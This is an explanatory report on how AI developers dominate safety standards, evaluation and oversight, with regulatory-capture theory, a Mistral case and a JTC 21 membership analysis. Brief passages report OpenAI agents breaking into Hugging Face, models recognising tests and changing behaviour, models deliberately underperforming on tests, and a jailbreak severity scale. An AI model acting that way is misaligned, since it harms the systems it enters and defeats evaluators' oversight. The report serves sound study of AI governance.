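# Industry dominance of AI safety standards, evaluation and oversight, and its effect on outside participation

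## The developers, standards bodies and evaluators involved

Oversight of AI safety means finding out what harm an AI model could do, agreeing on rules to prevent it, and checking that the company behind the model follows them. Developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), do much of this oversight themselves. They test their own models, help write the testing standards, and decide which outsiders may examine a model before release and how much they may see.

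The arrangement came under public pressure in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that by November California had sued OpenAI over that breach and dozens of other incidents, and that OpenAI had signed agreements for four outside organisations to examine its models from the inside. Supporters see the agreements as opening OpenAI to outside scrutiny, but critics object that the company chose its own examiners.

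### Standards, evaluations and oversight

A draft standard under discussion in late 2026 rates the severity of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale gives each jailbreak zero to three points on each of four criteria: how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, how many kinds of attack it serves, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. The total determines a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak scores zero for capability if the attacker could do the same with existing tools. Whoever judges what counts as an existing tool therefore helps decide which jailbreaks look serious.

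Researchers evaluate a model mostly by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. They test for capabilities, in hacking or biology for instance, and for bad behaviour such as lying. Developers use the results to add safeguards and sometimes to postpone a release. Some weaknesses remain no matter who runs the tests. A model that behaves well in a test may not do so in the world, and evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

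Overseeing a developer's conduct means examining the company as well as its models, including how it uses unreleased models internally, how it protects them from theft, and who decides that a model is safe enough to release. A model can do harm even if it is never released to customers. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that outside testers have mostly worked through a model's external interface before release, although much of the risk depends on how the developer uses and governs the model internally.

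Terms such as "assessment" and "audit" are used loosely, and the differences matter because an assessor who only checks claims may miss problems the claims don't cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training, and evaluation as any measurement or analysis of a model or the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers both. The paper reserves "audit" for a rigorous assessment that draws on non-public information, checks the developer's claims and compares its systems and practices with outside standards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessment more narrowly, as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical capabilities and safeguards.

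### The kinds of body

Formal standards organisations write standards through committees of national delegates and experts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards for worldwide use, while CEN and CENELEC write them for Europe. Companies can usually choose whether to follow these standards. But if a product meets a harmonised standard, which the European bodies write at the European Commission's request, authorities presume that it also meets the matching legal requirements.

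Developers also have their own associations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and the Forum drafted the jailbreak scale. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with other large AI companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the body would launch at the end of the year or in early 2027, without government oversight. It is modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, but with an important difference, since FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the new authority would set standards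 for testing before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or assesses the developer's safety practices. NPR quotes an estimate that there are a few dozen worldwide. The non-profits include METR, which measures how long a task an AI system can complete; SecureBio, which tests knowledge of biology; and Transluce. The consulting firm Accenture and the AI company Goodfire are commercial evaluators. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum operating conditions for their work. Twelve organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the forum's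 independence, finding that the same names recur on its members' boards.

Public institutes are government bodies that test models or develop methods for testing them. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues note that the institutes' pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Regulators and courts are separate from these institutes and have legal powers that they mostly use after something has gone wrong.

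Academics, civil society groups, unions and small firms are also involved. An outside participant is any person or organization that takes part in oversight and is not owned, governed or mainly funded by a developer.

### One developer in many roles

OpenAI holds several of these roles at once. It builds the GPT models, and its own teams assess their risks. It is also supplying tools and computing power for an assessment by Apollo Research, one of its four new assessors, according to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It helps to write standards through the Frontier Model Forum and the planned authority. In November, it joined nine other AI companies and six governments in a declaration that commits them to develop common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

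OpenAI has also written rules for its outside assessors. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) describes four areas and seven principles that the company published, including time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI chose the four assessors and in many cases approves the members of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

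| Role | Developer | Developers' association | Formal standards organisation | Third-party evaluator | Public institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the model | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Researches its risks | Yes, with full access | Shares members' methods | No | Yes, with the access it gets | Yes, with the access it gets |
| Supports others' research | Yes, with money, computing power or model access | Some grants | No | Rarely | Some grants |
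| Writes standards | Yes, through staff on committees and its own rules for assessors | Yes, for the industry | Yes, its main work | Some, such as AEF-1 | Some, mainly testing methods |
| Tests before release | Yes | No | No | If the developer invites it | Mostly by agreement with the developer |
| Chooses the evaluator | Yes | No, though the planned authority would certify auditors | No | No | No |
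| Controls access to models and records | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Oversees the developer's conduct | Yes, through internal governance | Planned | No | In part, when it works inside | In part |

Only the developer has an entry in every row. It alone builds the model, chooses the evaluator and controls access, so it also determines how much the other bodies can do in their own roles. Without the developer's invitation, even an evaluator with excellent methods can test only the public product.

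### Why oversight depends on developers

Some of this follows from the fact that a model sits on its developer's machines, so only the company that runs it can give outsiders access. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model and a variant that it called "railfree", along with access to the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. A year earlier, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys developers, that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model.

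Testing at this scale also takes computing power. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists time and computing resources among the burdens of repeating a developer's tests, and METR has disclosed that AI companies let it use their products without charging it for all the computing power it uses.

The Forum's report rightly says that internal teams know their systems and how they built them better than any outsider can. Few outsiders have the same skills, and many of those who do have worked for or alongside a developer. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need real expertise, which probably means they have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess.

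Internal records may be the hardest to do without. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time. A developer may run its most dangerous systems only in-house, and it may withhold details that would help criminals. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, which its answers alone might not reveal. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust, and they place the best current practice on the lowest level. Even when outsiders get access, the volume of material is a problem. Mother Jones recounts that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much to read that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers rated the agents' judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

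These facts explain why an evaluator needs a developer's cooperation, but an outside body with the power to demand access could choose the evaluator, set the timetable and approve the report instead of the developer. Hardly any law currently gives an outside body that power. NPR found no legal requirement for third-party evaluation, which the European Union's AI Act recommends but does not require for large developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies therefore hold all the bargaining power and "can almost dictate terms".

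Developers see their discretion differently. The Forum says they bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results, in a field with few qualified assessors and no settled technical standards. OpenAI made a similar case in a November statement to NPR, reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It said that no standards exist for assessments inside a developer, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns. Londono (2026) welcomes self-regulation more broadly in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He considers a voluntary framework released by the White House and leading AI companies to be a positive step in many ways.

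Brundage and colleagues accept that much of a developer's information is legitimately confidential, but they see a structural conflict of interest when a company racing to market judges whether its own product is too risky to sell. Confidentiality is a reason to limit who sees a record, but it gives the developer no special right to decide what an evaluator concludes from it.

### Dominance, capture, crowding out and independence

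Developers dominate an oversight body when they hold most of the seats, money, access or information it depends on, regardless of how they have used that power. Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry steers rules or oversight away from the public interest and towards its own.

Industry dominance and capture often go together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose that developers fill nine of the ten seats on a committee, and that it votes to guarantee evaluators 20 business days with every new model, the minimum that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. (SecureBio disclosed that it got four with OpenAI's Astra model.) Developers dominate that committee but haven't captured it, since it has adopted a strict rule that goes against their interests. Now suppose that a committee has equal numbers from developers, governments and civil society. A developer quietly offers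 the chair a well-paid job, and the chair lets the 20-day rule drop. That committee is captured even though its seats are evenly divided.

Crowding out is a decline in independent work that a developer causes through its own work, its funding or its control of access. It can happen without bad intent or a rule change. For example, if a developer hires the three people in a university group who study jailbreaks, the group's jailbreak research ends, though the developer's own safety work may well improve.

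An evaluator is independent if it can choose its methods, reach its conclusions and publish them without the developer steering it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets minimum conditions for this independence when evaluators work inside a developer. No developer should own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The evaluator should disclose and mitigate its conflicts of interest, meaning ties that could bias it or lead a reasonable outsider to suspect bias. It should also keep full editorial control over the published evaluation.

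An evaluator can pass one part of this test and fail another. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free computing power. But METR (2026) disclosed in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. Independence also doesn't guarantee a useful evaluation. An academic who has no obligations to the developer but tests only the public version of a model may miss what happens inside the company. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than people.

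### The order of the checks

A reader judging a particular committee, forum or contract can best start with a test for capture, because without one it is easy to mistake ordinary lobbying for wrongdoing. The next steps are to check who holds the seats and votes, then who funds the evaluators, and then on what terms a developer gives them access. After that, the reader can ask which outsiders have stopped taking part, or never could, and whether a developer is the cause. With those answers, the reader can weigh a developer's safety work against the participation it displaces, and decide which faults a public institute or a law could correct.

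## How to tell capture from ordinary influence

A developer that asks a government for a looser rule is lobbying, which is legal and sometimes useful. A critic who calls the result capture has to show that the rule shifted away from the public interest and that the industry's efforts helped cause the shift. Political economists have long explained why such shifts happen but have paid less attention to how to prove them.

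### Why industries organise, and what they want

The economist Mancur Olson studied why some groups act together and others don't. Lobbying takes time and money, but when it succeeds, the whole group benefits, including members who did nothing. In a large group, each member therefore has a reason to leave the work to someone else. Suppose that a safety rule would cost five developers $200 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 100 million people. Each side has $1 billion at stake, but a developer can easily justify hiring a lobbyist, while nobody would hire one to protect $10. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, George Stigler took from Olson the point that a compact group of producers will usually out-organise scattered consumers.

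Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it then works mainly for their benefit. A government can compel people, which no company can. An industry might use this power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers to entry over cash, because new firms would enter to claim a share of any subsidy. He estimated that American oil import quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, although half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

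Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits on four-wheel trucks were looser in states where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks competed less over long distances) and where the roads were better. Together, these three factors accounted for about half the variation between states. The railways' influence was obvious in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck serving one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck serving two or more, and so competing with the trains, could carry only 7,000.

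The pattern fits Stigler's theory, but it also fits a state that wants to protect its roads. We can't tell how a rule came about just from knowing who gained from it. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although later writers treat it as the founding text. Stigler also saw limits to what an industry could get. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, for example, so the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 per cent.

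### Influence over well-meaning officials

In Stigler's account, officials trade favours with an industry. The law professors Wendy Wagner and James Kwak describe how an industry can get the decisions it wants even from officials who are trying to serve the public.

Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) is about agencies that receive too much information. American administrative law doesn't limit what participants can submit, and it gives them reasons to submit more than anyone can read. Wagner argues that as the details pile up, only the best-informed insiders can still follow a decision. A developer could do the same to a standards committee by sending 3,000 pages of test results a week before a vote. Even if every page were accurate, a union with one part-time delegate would have to give up on the discussion.

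In his study of financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, Kwak argues that banks won over federal agencies partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. According to ProMarket, he identifies three channels for this "cultural capture": regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher social or intellectual status, and people they know socially. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this with the older account, in which some interests win because they find it easier to organise. Cultural capture is likely in AI safety because developers and their evaluators often share a professional background.

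Cultural capture is also very hard to prove. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and that data on regulators' social lives are scarce. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that the hard part was separating cultural capture from ideology. An official may favour light rules because she has always believed in them. The term also has no settled meaning. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 works, identifies seven descriptions of the concept and ten mechanisms.

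### The stricter test of Carpenter and Moss

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too readily. They ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

- State what the public interest is, in terms that someone else could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry acted deliberately to bring about the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

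Neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to show capture, since nearly every company has a motive to weaken the rules it lives under, and almost any rule leaves some firms better off than others. Carpenter and Moss give the example of American limits on cotton dust in factories. The large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they liked having a rule that newcomers would find expensive. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could also have survived through inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing American law.

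They also do not accept a famous 1892 letter as proof of capture. In it, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it contains only a prediction by someone with a stake in the outcome. To establish capture, someone would still have to show that the commission's decisions changed.

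One objection to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture is that hardly any case could meet it. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding, largely because people disagree about the public interest. Carpenter and Moss say the closest match is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines. Stigler had noted that the board hadn't allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even so, Carpenter and Moss say that proof of the industry's role remains elusive. They accept that their standard may miss some real cases, but think false accusations are currently the more common error.

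Proof of capture is a reasonable standard for making a public accusation or scrapping an institution, but it is too high for smaller precautions. A standards body can publish its minutes or require its members to declare their interests without first having proof that a developer has captured it.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule less useful, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. They suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. It also matters whether companies want more regulation or less. Stigler worried about industries that obtain rules to keep competitors out, while Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases in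 which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. In those cases, abolishing the rule would give the companies what they wanted.

### The test as a procedure

The test for capture in a particular AI rule or committee works best as the series of steps below. They separate what the industry did from the effect it had, because evidence of lobbying is much easier to find than evidence that lobbying worked.

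| Step | Evidence needed | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| State the public interest | A law's stated purpose, a body's charter or an earlier public commitment | The critic's own preferred policy |
| Show that the rule or its enforcement moved | Successive drafts, voting records, enforcement figures | A rule that has always been weak |
| Show that industry acted, and meant to | Letters, proposed wording, meeting records, internal messages | A motive or a benefit |
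| Show that the action made a difference | Company wording in the final text, the timing of changes, officials' accounts, a check of rival explanations | A meeting followed by a decision |
| Judge how far it went | A comparison with having no rule | A long list of lobbying tactics |

Defining the public interest in writing before judging a case prevents a critic from choosing a definition that fits the verdict. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the purpose of a statute that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This suits a regulator applying an existing law. It works less well when companies lobby over a draft law, and it doesn't work for a private forum without a statute. For the standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, a critic could use the authority's charter and the companies' own public commitments. If the charter promises testing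 before every major release and a later rule exempts internal models, the critic can compare the rule with the promise.

The choice of baseline also affects the answer. Suppose a committee first proposes 20 business days for outside testing, then 30, and finally adopts 15. The final period is half as long as in the second draft but only a quarter shorter than in the first, so a fair critic gives all three figures.

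Intent is usually the hardest to document, since companies seldom write down that a change would harm the public. A critic can sometimes infer it by comparing what a company tells legislators with what its own staff have told it about the risk. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard. They would count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and companies had deliberately worked to produce it.

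### Evidence from interviews and news reports

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with experts about how industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI. The team held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The team sought a variety of backgrounds and ideologies but relied partly on referrals and convenience sampling. They contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Interviewees saw a list of ways industry can exert influence, could add to it, and said which mattered most in AI.

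Agenda-setting, meaning steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. One example is arguing that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Interviewees also mentioned companies' voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which can become the starting point for legislation, though Wei and colleagues add that such policies can be beneficial. Advocacy, meaning direct contact with policymakers, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10 and the selective release of information in 9. Only one expert described the overload that worries Wagner, and only one suggested that companies might be deliberately slowing down standards committees.

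Most of the experts feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, and duties that would fall on the businesses using a model rather than on its developer. Only three discussed attempts to use AI policy against competitors, which is the main danger in Stigler's theory. Most did not believe that American AI policy was already captured.

Interviews are a good way to learn about dinners and private meetings that leave no public record, and to decide where to investigate further, but they can't show how often a tactic succeeds. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts considered agenda-setting important after seeing it on a list. Company staff might have described the same meetings differently, and the interviews took place before any of the general-purpose AI rules under discussion were in force. The experts also named 14 different goals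 for regulating AI, so they had no common measure of the public interest for judging policy changes.

Wei and colleagues supplement the interviews with public records. In 2023, industry organisations hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI. One interviewee reported that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials that year were with industry. Both numbers indicate who had access, but they would be the same even if officials had rejected every request.

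In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns, or "mechanisms", of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles (such as an official who owns shares in an AI company), pressure on the market, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then searched 100 news articles for these patterns.

The team drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that experts had collected, and used them to check and refine its list. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around four events: the British AI summit, the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the later summits in South Korea and France. A Google News search produced 24,629 results. The team kept only those from Reuters, filtered the titles by keyword and relevance, and sampled 75 of the remaining 181 articles.

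Two team members coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, shared at least one pattern for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. Discussion can catch a missed passage, but it doesn't show that a second team would reach similar totals, and the initial disagreement suggests that a second team might not.

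The final count was 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and evasion of the law. Evasion most often involved disregard for existing laws (17 per cent) or contentious interpretations of them (14 per cent), mostly concerning antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour. Forty-nine articles contained an argument that the team read as justifying capture. The most common, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, and 15 articles contained complaints about red tape.

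Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. The revolving door, in which people move between government and industry, appeared in 24 and 5 per cent respectively. The combined totals for the two samples may therefore mislead readers about how common these practices are. The Reuters sample has its own slant, because the title filter favoured words such as "Google", "CEO" and "antitrust", which probably brought in more corporate legal disputes.

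Press reports can sometimes show that policy changed. A journalist may compare two drafts of a bill, or obtain the letter in which a company asked for a deletion. But Birhane and colleagues coded the patterns and arguments in each article, without recording whether a rule later changed. Several of these patterns, such as hyping a product, complaining of unfair treatment or breaking privacy law, can occur without any change in policy. If regulators stop enforcing the privacy law a company broke, and the company worked to make them stop, that could be capture.

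Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish correlations or causal effects on regulation. Yet they conclude that their findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. Their data support the narrower claim that news reports often describe AI companies using tactics that could lead to capture.

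### Innocent explanations, and how to check them

Officials sometimes follow a developer's advice because it is good advice. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable, since companies have technical knowledge that governments lack. One of their interviewees recalled a congressional hearing where former senior officials who had fought cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange, mixing useful expertise with points that suited the company. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more pessimistic about this dependence, warning that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own.

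An official can reduce the problem by having someone without a stake check the claims that matter most. If a developer argues for a low score on the draft jailbreak scale because existing tools can already do what the jailbreak enables, a public institute can test those tools. If the claim holds up, the developer influenced the score by contributing expertise.

Requests for strict rules are harder to interpret. Stigler's theory suggests that a large developer might support a costly testing requirement because smaller rivals couldn't afford it, a tactic economists call raising rivals' costs. But a rule can hurt small firms and still protect the public. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of American drug approval, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. He also argues that banking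 reforms meant to make banks safer after the financial crisis drove many smaller banks out of business.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about developers' motives. One thought that some companies could sincerely support rules to protect public health and safety. Another suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, so that they would spend little more while their competitors caught up. A third thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, and that professions and industries threatened by AI, including lawyers, media companies and healthcare, might also try to sway a regulator.

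A developer's response to alternative proposals gives some indication of its motives. If a legislator offers to pay for small firms' safety tests with public funds, an objection from a developer is some evidence that it wants fewer rivals, because a developer that mainly wants safer models has little reason to object. Comparing a developer's private positions with its public ones can also help. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

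Critics may also see capture where there is only a disagreement about which risks matter. One interviewed expert complained that the focus on text and image generation leaves military, police and surveillance uses of AI unexamined. Companies may well encourage that focus, but a biologist who worries most about engineered pandemics could set the same priorities without any industry influence. To show capture, the critic would need evidence that policymakers gave surveillance more weight before the companies intervened, and a reason why the change was bad for the public.

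Accusations of capture can serve private interests too. Wei and colleagues doubt that some companies making them are sincere, and Carpenter and Moss observe that casual claims of capture often accompany demands to abandon a regulation. An accuser who opposes every form of AI regulation should meet the same standard of evidence as everyone else.

### A worked case: Mistral and the EU's AI Act

Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed independently brought up Mistral, a French developer. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, co-founded the company after leaving government. Wei and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report, say he then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would exempt Mistral from regulatory requirements. Birhane and colleagues list his move from government to Mistral as an example of the revolving door and describe him as a shareholder and adviser.

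**The public interest.** The Act's stated purpose, which Birhane and colleagues quote, is to promote human-centric and trustworthy AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Legislators were still negotiating the text when O lobbied, so this purpose expressed their aims but was not yet settled law. The two aims can also conflict. A defender of the exemption could say that lighter duties help a young European company spread the technology. A critic therefore needs a more specific claim, such as that a model's capacity for harm doesn't depend on its developer's size or on whether anyone can download it.

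The European Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in 2023, and the Act adopted in 2024 includes binding duties, with lighter ones for open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The law is therefore stricter for companies like Mistral than the first proposal was, although the open-source provision looks like a concession compared with the Parliament's version. A critic would have to compare the drafts article by article to establish how much protection the concession removed.

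**The industry's action** is the best-supported part of the case. Besides the reports about O, the interviewees described industry attempts to widen the open-source exemption and to raise the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced. O's letters or the records of his meetings would show exactly what he asked for and how he justified it.

The published evidence supports a finding that Mistral, a well-connected company, tried to weaken the Act, but it doesn't show that the lobbying changed the French government's position, so it doesn't establish capture. European interviewees said that lobbyists appealed to national interests to win better terms for local AI companies. But a government that already wanted a national champion might have supported the exemption without prompting from Mistral. To find out, an investigator would need to know what French officials proposed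 before and after they heard from the company, and whether its wording appeared in their proposals. Even if the lobbying did win a concession, this would probably be weak capture, since the Act still imposes duties on developers.

Companies can use the code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. Birhane and colleagues cite a commentary arguing that each draft diluted the code until its protections for human rights became optional. Critics can trace the change by comparing the drafts, and they have a firmer benchmark here because the Act was already law. The evidence so far shows that industry helped to draft the code, but not that it asked for the change. The companies' written comments on the human rights provisions would show whether they did, and the drafters' replies might show why the drafters agreed to it.

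## Who sits and votes in standards bodies, and how to open them to others

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid, but leaves much of the detail on how companies should meet them open. For example, the Act requires the risk that remains after safety measures to be "acceptable", but doesn't specify how much bias is acceptable in hiring software. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), a committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for that kind of detail. The committee works largely out of public view, and critics say that industry dominates it.

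### From a Commission request to a harmonised standard

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. In February 2026, the European Commission explained how a request for a standard eventually acquires legal effect:

1. The Commission sends the standards organisations a request that sets out what the standards must cover. It sent the first AI request in May 2023, before the Act became law, and an amended one in 2025.
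2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups draft the text. National standards bodies, such as France's AFNOR and Germany's DIN, appoint experts, and a few recognised European associations send representatives of their own.
3. The committee can hold an internal ballot on a draft, after which the working group goes through the comments.
4. The draft goes out to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body.
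5. The national standards bodies hold a formal vote. The experts who wrote the draft don't have individual votes.
6. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they can't vote and don't write the text. After publication, a member state or the European Parliament can still object to a standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

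Publication in the Official Journal gives a harmonised standard its legal effect, called the presumption of conformity. The first AI standard to reach this stage was EN 18286, on quality management, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. A company that sells hiring software and follows EN 18286 doesn't have to persuade a regulator that its quality controls are good enough. The presumption covers only the Act's article on quality management, so the company must show separately that it meets its other duties, such as managing risk.

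Companies can try to prove compliance without following the standard, but the European Ombudsman's 2025 letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that following it can be the only way in practice.

Full compliance with a standard doesn't guarantee a good result. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, explained that a standard might prescribe steps for finding and correcting bias in data, and a company could complete every step and still sell a system that discriminates. Whoever chooses the steps therefore has considerable say over how much the law protects people.

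### Who is on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish JTC 21's membership, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal each other's identity or employer without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct the list from public sources. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added people whom others had described as members and a few whose conference profiles mentioned it. In January 2025 it reported finding 143 people.

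The committee has more members than the search found. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives more than 200 registered experts, while *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives more than 300. If there are exactly 300, the search missed 157. The last two columns below show each group's share if none of those 157 people belonged to it, and if all of them did.

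| Group | People found | Share of the 143 | Lowest possible share of 300 | Highest possible share of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% | 18% | 70% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% | 8% | 60% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% | 8% | 60% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% | 4% | 57% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% | 10% | 62% |
| Companies and consultancies together | 78 | 55% | 26% | 78% |

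The extremes are very unlikely, because they require all or none of the missing people to come from one group. In a committee of 300, companies and consultancies would need 151 members for a majority. The search found 78, so they would need another 73, or 46 per cent of the people it missed. In a committee of 200, they would need only 40 per cent of those missed. Since they make up 55 per cent of the people found, they probably do have a majority, unless the search was much better at finding them than at finding others.

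Corporate Europe Observatory's list of committee members may overrepresent consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work, because a civil servant may never mention it online. The organisation sees no reason to assume such a bias, and several of its sources thought the list looked accurate, although it couldn't confirm every individual's membership.

In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority, and called this a natural feature of highly technical work. But in its reply of February 2026, it said a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on the standards bodies' password-protected platform, and the Commission didn't say how many members had responded.

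Both answers could be right if the membership changed, but the difference could also come from how the questionnaire classified consultants. In Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 65 of the 143 people (45 per cent) belong to neither a company nor a consultancy. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independents, the figure would be 89, or 62 per cent. Consultants don't have to disclose who pays them, so outsiders can't tell which classification is fairer. A published table with the number of responses and a separate row for consultants would largely settle the matter.

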